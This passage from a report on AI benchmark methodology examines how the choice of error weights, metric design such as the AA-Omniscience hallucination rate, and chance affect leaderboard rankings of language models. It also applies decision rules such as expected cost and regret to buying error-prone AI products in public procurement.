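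A sensible rule is to use a veto only for failures that no amount of good work could excuse, to apply it at the level where the harm occurs, and to report the number of violations separately. Other failures are better handled with weights, because a veto treats a task with one violation the same as a task with ten.

### Published tests of other weights

Several research teams have re-ranked their own results under other weights and compared the rankings using measures such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation measures how closely the models' positions in the two rankings agree. Both are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, but values in between are not directly comparable across the two measures.

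In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. The overall score is the plain average of nine measures, three calculated by formula and six judged by another language model. The researchers left out each measure in turn, gave the two families of measures equal weight, split the judged measures into two groups, and replaced the average with the median. Kendall's tau was at least 0.974 every time, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places, and the same three models stayed on top.

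This result is not conclusive, because the new weights were never far from the old ones. Leaving out one measure of nine raises the weight of each of the others from 11.1% to 12.5%. A buyer might care mainly about whether the final answer is correct. On that measure, GPT-5.4 scores 3.00 out of 5, while the overall leader, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 2.65. If the other measures share the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.4 ranks first once the weight on correct final answers passes about 48%. That is a modest weight for a buyer who will act on the answers without looking at the steps.

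In the same table, Claude Opus 4.6 scores at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine measures, so no choice of weights could rank Sonnet 4.6 higher.

A much larger change appeared in a study of whether language models can stand in for people in surveys. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire as those people. Their score combines five components:

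- the spread of answers (25% of the weight)
- the correlations between answers (25%)
- the reliability of the scales (20%)
- a chain of effects from attitudes to work performance (20%)
- differences between demographic groups (10%)

They fixed these weights before running any model, which rules out choosing them to suit a favourite.

With equal weights, the new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the original. When the ranking used only correlations and reliability, weighted 50% each, its Spearman correlation with the original was 0.50, and the top model was different from the one under equal weights.

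The weights also affected whether a language model was worth using for this purpose. The researchers compared the models with a statistical program that imitates patterns in other people's answers without a language model. Under the original weights, the best language model scored 0.81 and the program scored 0.82. Under weights that favoured the last two components, the best language model scored 0.796 and the program scored 0.704. The correlation of 0.99 alone would not have revealed this reversal.

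Liu and Ren's score gives 30% of the weight to the component with the moving ceiling, 20% to how often a model uses phrases such as "I think", and 50% to how many of its sentences take a position. They then apply a bonus for consistency. They tried four other sets of weights and also removed the bonus. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order of the top three changed, so they declined to name a winner.

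They also concede that the component with the moving ceiling compares the wrong pair of prompts, and that a future version should recalculate it or report it separately. By their published figures, leaving it out moves DeepSeek-V3.2 from first place to third and puts Gemma 3 27B first. The decision to include a component can matter more than its exact weight.

The table compares these tests. The third column shows the share of the total weight that the new weighting moves from some components to others.

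| Study | New weights | Weight moved | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | all five components equal | 10% | Spearman 0.99 |
| Cao and colleagues | any one measure left out | 11% | tau 0.974 to 1 |
| Cao and colleagues | two families of measures equal | 17% | tau 0.974 |
| Liu and Ren | four other sets of weights | 17–20% | tau 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Liu and Ren | one component only | 50–80% | tau 0.21 to 0.79 |
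| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | two components only | 55% | Spearman 0.50 |

In these three studies, shifting up to a fifth of the weight changed the rankings little, while shifting half or more often changed them a lot. Three studies are too few to establish a general rule, but a claim that a ranking is "robust to the weights" means little without the size of the weight change tested.

### Why the rankings looked so stable

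One reason a ranking may barely change with the weights is that the criteria are correlated. If every criterion ranked the models in the same order, no weights could change that order. In the results from Cao and colleagues, the rankings by relevance of the tool calls and by progress per step have a Spearman correlation of 0.96, so shifting weight between these two measures barely changes the overall ranking. Efficiency, however, has a correlation of about −0.24 with progress, partly because the weakest model made hardly any tool calls and so earned a perfect efficiency score.

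A ranking can be stable under different weights because the better models are better at everything, and then a buyer need not worry about the weights. But in this benchmark one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all six judged measures, and a judge that scores an answer highly on one measure may raise its scores on the others. When the researchers used a judge from another company, two pairs of models swapped places, more than under any of the new weights they tried. The thirteen models also range from very weak to very strong, so they will mostly keep their order under any sensible score, whereas a buyer usually has to choose among the top few.

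Different kinds of error may be less closely linked than different kinds of skill, because developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. Rankings that add up harms could therefore depend more on the weights than these examples suggest, though none of the three studies tested that.

A fourth study did vary the costs of errors and found no change in its conclusions. Wan and Han (2026), in *Strength Is Not Value*, ranked rules for finding mistakes in tables of data, not AI models. One such rule might be that rows with the same postcode should name the same city. They planted errors in three real tables and checked whether three standard measures of a rule's strength picked out the rule with the lowest cost. On two tables, the measures never did, at any ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost from 0.1 to 10. On the third, one measure succeeded in about 52% of runs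 at every ratio tested, and the other two never did.

The hundredfold range of ratios, from 0.1 to 10, was an easier test than it looks. On one of the two tables where every measure failed, the best rule usually made no errors of either kind, so no ratio could make another rule better. On the other, its weighted error total was typically 4 with equal weights, while the chosen rules averaged about 4,400 more. No ratio in the range can close a gap that large. The result supports the study's point that a strong rule can be a poor detector, but it doesn't show how much the ratio matters when models perform similarly.

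The way criteria are grouped can also make a reweighting test impossible to fail. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed a Korean study in which three readers scored six student essays and 24 essays by four language models on 16 criteria. The models averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the students 53.4. Giving equal weight to content, organisation and expression left the students last, though two of the models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swapped ranks.

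Every model beat the students on all three of those dimensions, so no weights on the dimensions could have put the students ahead. But the students had the highest average on one individual criterion, creative content, with 4.4 out of 10 against 2.8 for the best model. They would overtake all four models if that criterion carried about 62% of the weight instead of 10%. The readers agreed poorly about creativity, and few teachers would give it that much weight, but the judge of a writing competition might.

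In all five studies, the team that produced the analysis also chose the alternative weights used to test it. Each team therefore had an interest in a stable result when it decided how far to vary the weights. That isn't evidence of bad faith, and two of the teams reported results that weakened their own rankings. A team whose ranking changed a lot under other weights might also leave the test out of its paper, so the published examples probably overstate how stable rankings are. None of the five took its alternative weights from a survey of users, and none searched for the smallest change in weights that would displace the top model. An outsider can run that search on any leaderboard that publishes its component scores, as the 48% figure for FinTrace shows.

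## Reporting fragile rankings on a leaderboard

The organisation that runs a leaderboard can print beside each rank how easily that rank would change if errors were weighted differently. Readers should not have to work this out, because the organisation already has the numbers.

### What to publish

A leaderboard that adds up errors should list the number of errors of each type and the number of answers tested for every model. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own, and anyone can see when a rank depends on one or two severe errors.

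A leaderboard should state the reason for its default weights. Suppose the staff who correct a model's answers spend about three times as long on a serious error as on a minor one, and three times as long on a severe error as on a serious one. That justifies weights of 1, 3 and 9 for a firm whose main cost is staff time. Hospital staff who read this reason will see that they need other weights, because their main concern is harm to patients.

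A leaderboard should show, for each pair of adjacent models, the smallest change in weights that would swap them. Only adjacent pairs need checking, because the first models to swap as the weights gradually change are always next to each other. The leaderboard should also give each model's range of ranks over all plausible weights, and show a tie wherever the data cannot distinguish two models.

The table does this for models X, Y and Z from the previous section, assuming each answered its own set of 100,000 questions. The weights are for minor, serious and severe errors, and the totals are weighted errors per 1,000 answers.

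| Model | Errors per 1,000 | 1:2:4 | 1:3:9 (default) | 1:10:20 | 1:10:100 | Rank range from weights | Rank range from chance, at the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 / 10 / 1 | 64 (2nd) | 79 (joint 1st) | 160 (2nd) | 240 (1st) | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Y | 20 / 14 / 2 | 56 (1st) | 80 (joint 1st) | 200 (3rd) | 360 (3rd) | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Z | 60 / 4 / 2 | 76 (3rd) | 90 (3rd) | 140 (1st) | 300 (2nd) | 1–3 | 3 |

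The rank range from weights covers every weighting that keeps the agreed order of severity. The four weightings shown give the same range here, but a few examples can miss a model's best or worst rank, so the leaderboard should search all permitted weightings.

At the default weights, X's 20 extra minor errors add 20 to its total compared with Y's. Its 4 fewer serious errors and 1 fewer severe error save 12 + 9 = 21, so X leads by 1. Raising the minor weight by 5% would remove that lead. If every weight may move at once, each in the direction that hurts the leader, the smallest percentage change that produces a tie is

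**lead / sum of the weighted differences, all counted as positive**

For X and Y this is 1/(20 + 12 + 9), or about 2.4%. For Y and Z it is 10/(40 + 30), or about 14%. If only one weight changed, the smallest sufficient change for Y and Z would be a 25% cut in the minor weight. Nobody can justify error weights to within 2.4%, so the order of X and Y would be fragile even with unlimited data.

X's lead of 1 also has a margin of error of about 4, so the table shows a tie. All the other gaps between neighbours are larger than their margins of error. With only 1,000 answers from each model, however, no two models could be distinguished at any of the four weightings, and the leaderboard should list all three as tied.

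### Why chance and weights need separate columns

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably 14 public benchmarks rank models. For each benchmark, they drew 5,000 smaller sets of tasks at random and ranked every model on each set. They then gave each model a rank interval containing at least 80% of its ranks. Going down the leaderboard, they kept models in the same tier as long as all their intervals shared at least one rank.

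In 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier included more than one model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the leading tier included 13 of 173 entries. Two of these tied for first with 79.2%, and both had rank intervals from 1 to 6. The instruction-following part of LiveBench has only 50 tasks, and its leading tier included 19 of 81 models.

The number of models that share a tier depends partly on the convention used to set the intervals. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries if the intervals contain 80% of the ranks, and 29 if they contain 99%. The random sets for that benchmark also had only about 270 tasks instead of 500, so the intervals are wider than the full test would give. Tiers are a good way to display a long list, but overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal, so it is better to compare two models directly when their order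 matters.

The winner's score also needs careful reporting, because the top model has usually been lucky as well as good. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points.

The study takes each benchmark's scoring as given, so its intervals do not cover disagreement about weights. By the study's approximation, four times as many tasks would halve the expected inflation of the winner's score due to luck, but no number of tasks can determine whether a serious error is three times or ten times as bad as a minor one. In the sample table, Z is third at the default weights and chance is very unlikely to explain that rank, yet Z ranks first at 1:10:20. If a single range combined both sources of uncertainty, readers could not tell whether to collect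 more data or think harder about how bad each error is.

### Three sets of weights in one year

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a prominent leaderboard, is a weighted average of several benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, the test that separates wrong answers from refusals, enters the index as two components, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate. The non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong.

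Version 4.0 of the index, in January 2026, gave accuracy and non-hallucination 6.25% each, as VentureBeat reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for non-hallucination in version 4.1. Version 4.2 raised them to 10% and 5% in September, and version 5.0 kept those weights in October.

The table applies each set of weights to two pairs of models, using figures published when the models were released or soon after. In the first pair, Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. For the second pair, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1, and 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The leads are in index points and are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate alone.

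| Version | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro | Fable 5's lead over Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 4.1 | 8% | 4% | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 4.2 to 5.0 | 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.27 |

Although neither model's answers changed, the change in June removed about three-quarters of Opus's lead. That is enough to matter in an index where adjacent models are often a point apart. The announcement said that version 4.1 put more weight on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out multi-step work with software tools, but it did not explain why accuracy should now count twice as much as non-hallucination.

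In both pairs, the effect of a weight is also hard to guess from its size. With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro beats Opus 4.5 by 13 to 10, and the two Fable models tie. Weights of 10% and 5% seem to penalize wrong answers less, but they put Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 ahead.

### Correct answers that lower the index

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of non-correct responses, which include questions the model declined. When a model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, the number of wrong answers stays the same but the number of non-correct responses falls, so the hallucination rate rises.

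For a model with high accuracy, the rise in hallucination rate can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of questions correct and about 12% wrong, had a hallucination rate of about 12/21, or 57%. Suppose it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its hallucination rate to 12/20, or 60%. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14, so its score would fall slightly even though it answered more questions correctly.

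If Fable could fix 1% of its answers that were wrong, replacing them with "I don't know" would add 0.24 points, while replacing them with correct answers would add only 0.21. At the current weights, "I don't know" adds more than a correct answer whenever the share of wrong answers exceeds twice the square of the share of questions not answered correctly. The two components therefore imply a different wrong-answer penalty for each model, as F1 does.

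The effect is a few hundredths of a point, too small to change many ranks by itself. The hallucination rate is useful on its own for measuring whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, but it works poorly when added to accuracy. Subtracting the share of all questions answered wrong would instead make the penalty for each wrong answer fixed. With a 10% weight on accuracy and 5% on that share, a wrong answer would subtract half as much as a correct one adds.

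Such flaws matter more when developers train their models to do well on a test. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed AA-Omniscience to discourage guessing, but its score can reward declining to answer more than it rewards knowledge, which also makes it a poor target for developers.

### What readers can recompute

Readers can recalculate the AA-Omniscience score at any penalty from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes part of the question set. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, so a buyer who tests a different prompt or penalty on the public questions can get a fair idea of the results on the full set.

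Rebuilding the whole index is almost possible. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, calculates a score for each of the index's four categories from the benchmark results on each model's page. The scores for Mistral Large 4 are 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05. The official total is 26.0.

Other totals can differ more because the index uses a frozen Elo rating from AA-Briefcase, a test of office work worth 15% of the index, while the rating on the model's page keeps changing. If that rating changed by 100 points, a reader's total would be off by 0.75. Missing results are a bigger obstacle. On 2 November 2026, soon after version 5.0 appeared, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a total for that version.

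Readers cannot test some weights from the scores. The hallucination rate groups partly correct answers with refusals, so a reader cannot give a partly correct answer half a point. The scores also don't measure how harmful each wrong answer would be, and on AutomationBench-AA they don't separate broken guardrails from unfinished work.

VentureBeat reported the company's estimate that the index has a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. Repeats measure how much scores vary from run to run, not how the ranking would change with different tasks or weights.

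When a leaderboard revises its method, it is hard to tell from total scores alone why rankings changed. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the scores, listed MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5 on 7 June. Nine days later, under version 4.1, DeepSeek led by 44 to 42. The cause of the swap is unclear from the totals because version 4.1 changed the weights, upgraded three tests and removed a fourth, and the copy does not state which DeepSeek setting it used.

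An organiser can separate the effects of new weights and new tests by publishing two rankings at each revision, one with the old tests and new weights and one with the new tests and new weights. A list of the model pairs that swapped places at each step would be much more informative than Artificial Analysis's (2026) assurance, given with a minor update in August, that rankings "remain largely consistent".

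### Indices for particular kinds of work

Artificial Analysis also offers six indices for fields of work. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists their components and weights, which depend on how often each capability appears in a field's tasks. The company bases these frequencies on an occupational classification similar to O*NET, a widely used catalogue of what people do in their jobs.

| Index | Field knowledge | Non-hallucination |
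|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% |
| Legal | 30% | 15% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 10% |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% |
| Engineering | 30% | none |
| Economics | 30% | none |

Frequency is a reasonable guide to which skills a job needs, but a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. In the healthcare index, non-hallucination means avoiding invented drug interactions, doses and guidelines. It gets less weight than avoiding invented cases does in the legal index, even though an invented dose could kill someone. In engineering, there is no separate penalty for a made-up load limit, although any wrong answer still lowers accuracy.

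Frequency may not be the whole basis for the weights, either. In an earlier version of the methodology, available in German, Artificial Analysis gave non-hallucination 5% in finance and 10% in law, before raising both to 15%. The finance weight tripled without a matching rise in how often accountants invent figures. The company may well have had a good reason, such as the harm invented figures do, and stating it would help readers judge whether the new weight suits them.

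The leaders in these indices can be very close. On Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index*, Gemini 4 Neon scored 64 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63, and both scored 65 on its *Finance & Accounting Index*. A small change in weights could remove a one-point lead. If Neon were 10 points ahead on one component and Fable 10 points ahead on another, moving 5% of the total weight from the first to the second would produce a tie.

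Sometimes the same model ranks first whichever index is used. At one point in 2026, The Decoder found that Claude Fable 5 led all six indices, while the models below the top tier changed places from field to field. The indices differ in their questions as well as their weights, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the weights. The legal index, for example, counts only the law questions from AA-Omniscience.

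### One headline number or several profiles

Most people who visit a leaderboard want to see the models ranked, and any ranking that combines several scores implies weights. An organiser who doesn't choose default weights leaves the choice to journalists and resellers, who may not explain theirs. A default also gives people a common score to discuss. Artificial Analysis argues that its index is a more useful synthesis than any other metric, but acknowledges that it may not suit every use.

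Developers also benefit from a stable index, because they can tell whether a new model is better than the last one. But the index went through nine numbered versions between January and November 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, and Artificial Analysis reported a score of 51 with version 4.3 in September, after bringing in harder tests. Replacing tests that have become too easy is sensible, but it makes stability a weaker argument against publishing more than one set of weights.

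A single score also hides differences that matter to particular users. Under version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53, but models with the same total can have quite different strengths. A user with specific priorities should not treat such models as interchangeable.

A leaderboard can show how rankings change with the weights by offering several weight profiles, but each added profile makes the page harder to read. A reader faced with a dozen profiles will probably use the first one listed, which makes it the default in effect. Each profile also needs a justification, because adding profiles without one only adds more arbitrary choices.

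A leaderboard would probably work best if it showed one default order, the reason for choosing it, each model's rank range, and three or four profiles for clearly different users. For X, Y and Z, the profiles might describe an office that checks every answer, a firm that checks a sample, and a clinic that acts on answers directly. Readers in a hurry would still get a single list, but they would also see that Z, third in the default order, could be first for another user.

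### When vendors choose the profile

With several profiles, more vendors can claim first place. In the sample table, Y's vendor can truthfully advertise first place at 1:2:4, Z's vendor at 1:10:20, and X's vendor at 1:10:100.

Luck makes this worse. If ten models were equally good, each would have a 10% chance of coming first on any one profile and a 47% chance of coming first on at least one of six independent profiles. Real profiles share many tests, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing the most favorable profile still adds to the inflation that Xu and colleagues found in winners' scores.

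Organisers can limit the problem by setting the profiles, and giving their reasons for them, before they see the results, and by changing the profiles only in a new version. Otherwise a vendor can ask for a profile that suits its model. Organisers can also require anyone who uses the leaderboard's name in advertising to quote the default rank and the rank range next to the claim, with the version and date. For example, a vendor could advertise its model as "first for office work, second overall, range 1 to 3", which is still good publicity and much harder to misread than "number one".

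An organiser should award a model first place on a profile only if its lead is larger than the margin of error, and should apply a stricter standard when there are many profiles. Otherwise the models should share first place.

None of this can stop a vendor from choosing its own weights once the component scores are public. Withholding the scores would be a bad remedy, because buyers and rivals need them to check a vendor's claim to first place. If the vendor has to give presentation 60% of the weight to come first, a competitor can find that out in a few minutes and say so.

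## Choosing a model to buy when the weights are uncertain

A leaderboard can list two models as tied, but a buyer usually has to choose one. Suppose a public agency wants software that flags incorrect invoices. Checking a flagged invoice costs about €30 in staff time, while paying an incorrect one costs somewhere between €300 and €1,800 on average. One miss therefore costs as much as 10 to 60 false alarms.

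The agency tests two products on the same 10,000 past invoices, of which 200 (2%) are incorrect.

| Product | Misses | False alarms | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 784 | 10% | 8% |
| B | 40 | 294 | 20% | 3% |

Choosing A avoids 20 misses but adds 490 false alarms, so A ranks higher only if one miss counts for more than 490/20 = 24.5 false alarms. That ratio is well inside the agency's range. At any ratio in the range, both products have a lower total weighted error than flagging every invoice or none, so the agency should buy one of them.

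### Before the bids arrive

The agency should set its range of costs and write down its rule for choosing before it opens any bids. A buyer of a language model can do the same with the penalty for wrong answers. The buyer should also decide beforehand how to score questions that its documents don't answer, because that choice determined the ranking in the retrieval-product study.

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires public buyers to state the relative weight of each award criterion in the procurement documents, unless they decide on price alone. They may give a weight as a range with "an appropriate maximum spread". If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, they must list the criteria in decreasing order of importance.

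These rules may change. In a press release of 9 September 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the current directives with a single regulation. The release is reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law. Quality would normally carry at least 30% of the weight, and a buyer who gave it less would have to explain how else it would ensure quality. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal.

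In the UK, the government's *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts* explains that buyers must describe how they will assess tenders and state whether failing a criterion disqualifies a bidder. They must also indicate the criteria's relative importance, by percentages, a ranking or some other description. Under the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023), a buyer using the competitive flexible procedure may refine the criteria and their importance before it invites final tenders, but only if the tender documents allow for it. The buyer must then reissue the documents, and can't make a change that would have let an eliminated supplier through an earlier round. (Devolved Scottish bodies follow separate rules.)

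US federal buyers can disclose less. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires the solicitation to state all significant factors and their relative importance, but not the rating method. With a narrow exception for some defence, NASA and Coast Guard contracts, the solicitation must also state whether the non-price factors combined are significantly more important than price, about equal to it or significantly less important.

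The government is rewriting this regulation, and agencies already use new text under temporary deviations, such as the one in the US Department of Commerce's *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025). Proposed permanent rules were open for comment until 23 July 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) from ASA, a contractors' association. But the duties to state the relative importance of evaluation factors come from statutes, which a new regulation cannot repeal. The GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, lists the statutory rules on evaluation factors among those the new text keeps.

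None of these provisions mentions the costs of different errors. The EU's option of a range suits an uncertain cost ratio, but a range alone doesn't determine the winner when the products' ranking changes within it. The directive also forbids criteria that leave the buyer an unrestricted choice. Publishing the formula, the range and the decision rule together is safest, even where the law requires less. Vendors may then tune their thresholds to the published costs, which is what the agency wants as long as those costs are real and the test cases stay secret.

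### Testing on the buyer's own cases

The agency should ask for each product's score on every test invoice as well as its yes-or-no decision. Without the scores, the agency cannot try other thresholds or tell whether a poor result comes from a poor model or a badly chosen threshold.

The test cases should come from the agency's own files, because error rates often vary by place. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial program on 22,673 breast scans from three devices in a Swiss screening programme and found that its performance varied considerably by device. The scans included only 130 cancers, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but a hospital with one of these devices would still be unwise to rely on an average over all three.

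Vendors' claims about saved work need the same care. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, lists reductions of about 38% to 63% in screen-reading workload. It does not average them because the saving depends on the threshold the operator chooses. A vendor who quotes a saving should therefore also state how many cases the product misses at that threshold.

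### Three rules for choosing

If a false alarm costs one unit, A's errors cost 20*r* + 784 and B's cost 40*r* + 294, where *r* is the cost ratio. The agency could choose the product with the lowest expected cost, the lowest worst-case cost or the lowest maximum regret. Regret is how much more the chosen product costs than the product that would have been best at the true costs.

| Measure, for ratios from 10 to 60 | A | B |
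|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, if all ratios are equally likely | 1,484 | 1,694 |
| Worst-case cost | 1,984 | 2,694 |
| Largest regret | 290 | 710 |

A's regret is largest at a ratio of 10, where A costs 984 and B costs 694. B's regret is largest at a ratio of 60. All three rules select A, but each rule has a weakness that could matter in another purchase.

Calculating expected cost requires probabilities for the ratio, and the agency has no good evidence for them. If every doubling of the ratio were equally likely, the average ratio would be 27.9 instead of 35, and A's lead would shrink from 210 to 68. A somewhat lower range of ratios would put B first.

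Worst-case cost compares the products only at the top of the range, because both cost more as misses become more expensive. If the range were 10 to 25, A would still have the lower worst-case cost, at 1,284 versus 1,294, even though B would be cheaper at almost every ratio in the range, by as much as 290.

Largest regret takes both ends of the range into account, but it can depend on a product that nobody would buy. Suppose the ratio ranges from 10 to 40. A's largest regret is then 290 and B's is 310, so A is preferred. Now a third vendor offers product C, which misses 60 incorrect invoices and raises 60 false alarms. At a ratio of 10, C's total cost is slightly lower than B's, which raises A's largest regret to 324 and leaves B's at 310. B is now preferred, although C comes last with a largest regret of 876. Adding C doesn't change the order of A and B under expected cost or worst-case cost.

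Expected cost is probably the best default for a buyer that can absorb the loss if its guess about the costs is wrong. Here, the largest regret for either product is 710 × €30 = €21,300 per 10,000 invoices, which a large agency can bear. The largest regret is still worth reporting beside the expected cost, because it shows how much the buyer could lose by choosing the wrong product. Worst-case cost suits a small organisation that could go bankrupt after a run of expensive misses.

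### Ranges in money

In the calculations above, the agency knows what a false alarm costs but is unsure what a miss costs. Suppose instead that a miss is known to cost €1,800, while a false alarm could cost anything from €30 to €180 because a check may delay a supplier's payment. The cost ratio still ranges from 10 to 60.

| Measure, per 10,000 invoices | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, if all false-alarm costs are equally likely | €118,320 | €102,870 |
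| Worst-case cost | €177,120 | €124,920 |
| Largest regret | €52,200 | €21,300 |

Under all three rules, the buyer now chooses B. A low ratio now means that false alarms are expensive, so choosing the wrong model at that end of the range loses much more money than before.

Measuring costs in false alarms works at a single ratio, but it can mislead when a rule compares or averages costs across several ratios, because the cost of a false alarm in euros may differ between them. The agency should therefore set a range in euros for each kind of error, and use the ratio only to find the point at which the models swap ranks.

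### How a losing bid can change the winner

Buyers often give the cheapest bid full marks for price and score the others in proportion. If quality is worth up to 60 points and price up to 40, each bid's price score is 40 × the lowest price / its own price.

| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total without F | Total with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | €100,000 | 50 | 82 | 66 |
| E | €80,000 | 43 | 83 | 63 |
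| F | €40,000 | 10 | – | 50 |

Without F, E wins by one point. F's low price halves the price scores of the other two, so E's advantage on price falls from 8 points to 4. D's advantage on quality is still 7 points, so D now wins, even though neither D nor E has changed and F comes last. A vendor could exploit this by arranging for a partner to submit a cheap bid that has no chance of winning.

Scoring prices against a fixed amount published in advance prevents this. For software that makes countable errors, it is simpler to add the price to the cost of the errors, which removes the need for a separate price weight. If A costs €3,000 more than B per 10,000 invoices, the difference equals the cost of 100 more false alarms at €30 each, so the swap point rises from 24.5 to 590/20 = 29.5. The EU directive allows a cost-effectiveness approach such as life-cycle costing, which seems to permit this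 calculation, though a public buyer should check with a lawyer.

### Different products for different sites

Suppose the agency has a second office where only 1% of invoices are incorrect. If the error rates stay the same, 10,000 invoices there would produce 10 misses and 792 false alarms with A, and 20 misses and 297 false alarms with B. The swap point is now 495/10 = 49.5.

At a cost ratio of 35, the agency should choose A at the first office, where A costs 1,484 and B costs 1,694. It should choose B at the second office, where A costs 1,142 and B costs 997.

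For every 10,000 invoices, using B instead of A at the second office saves the equivalent of 145 false alarms, or €4,350. A second contract, with its own training and maintenance, could easily cost more than that. If the agency must use one product and the two offices handle equal numbers of invoices, their combined swap point is about 33, so A is narrowly better at a ratio of 35.

### When it pays to learn more first

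The agency may be able to learn more about its costs before it chooses. For the first office, where a false alarm costs €30 and all ratios from 10 to 60 are equally likely, A is the better choice on average. But there is a 29% chance that the true ratio is below 24.5, and the average regret in those cases is 145. Knowing the exact ratio would save an average of 0.29 × 145, or the equivalent of about 42 false alarms per 10,000 invoices, worth €1,260. An agency that will process only 10,000 invoices over the whole contract should buy A without further study. One that will process a million could save up to €126,000, so a study of what misses cost would be well worth paying for.

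Such a study only needs to show whether the average miss costs more or less than 24.5 × €30 = €735. Lowering the top of the range from €1,800 to €1,500 wouldn't help, because both figures are above €735, but checking a sample of past overpayments might answer the question within a week. The staff who do this work shouldn't know which product a low estimate would favour.

A larger test is worth less here. Suppose the products share 15 misses and 200 false alarms. At a ratio of 35, A's lead of 210 has a margin of error of about 370, and it would take about 440 more incorrect invoices to bring the margin below the lead. A is still the better choice on this evidence, and if it turns out to be the wrong one, the loss is likely to be small. If the agency had no view about the difference between the products before the test, perfect knowledge of their error rates would save only about 12 false alarms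 per 10,000 invoices. For a buyer who already knew its costs but had tested the products on only 20 positive cases, more testing might well be a better use of the money.

The agency can also choose a model now and keep the right to change its threshold later. Suppose A has a stricter setting with 45 misses and 200 false alarms. If the agency learns its true costs in the first months of use and can switch between A's two settings, A's errors will cost at most about 23 false alarms more than B's, compared with 290 if it can't switch. On average, the right to switch saves the equivalent of about 45 false alarms per 10,000 invoices, roughly as much as learning the ratio before buying. The contract should also give the agency each case's score and let it repeat the test after every software update, since an update can change the error rates.

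Changing a threshold can matter a lot in practice. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a tuberculosis screening project in the Philippines that used an X-ray program called qXR. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. If 5% of the people screened had tuberculosis, the higher threshold would save about 61 more tests for each extra case missed. These figures are rough estimates, because most of the people the program cleared never had a laboratory test.

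### Two chest X-ray products

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, published on 27 September 2026, is one of the newest head-to-head tests of commercial products that a buyer can re-rank using different error weights. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues ran two products, called V and W here, on 1,707 chest X-rays at a Turkish hospital. They used CT scans to confirm what each patient had, but counted an abnormality as missed only if it was visible on the X-ray. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

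| Finding | Misses, V / W | False alarms, V / W | V costs less if one miss counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 30 / 91 | 18 / 7 | more than 0.18 false alarms |
| Nodule (a small spot on the lung) | 56 / 97 | 146 / 92 | more than 1.3 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 75 / 186 | 195 / 85 | more than 0.99 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 8 / 3 | 20 / 383 | less than 73 |
| Airspace disease (such as pneumonia) | 433 / 407 | 278 / 267 | never |

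The two products have the same accuracy on pleural effusion, 85%, because their swap point there is almost exactly 1. Most hospitals would consider a missed effusion worse than a false alarm, so they should prefer V for this finding.

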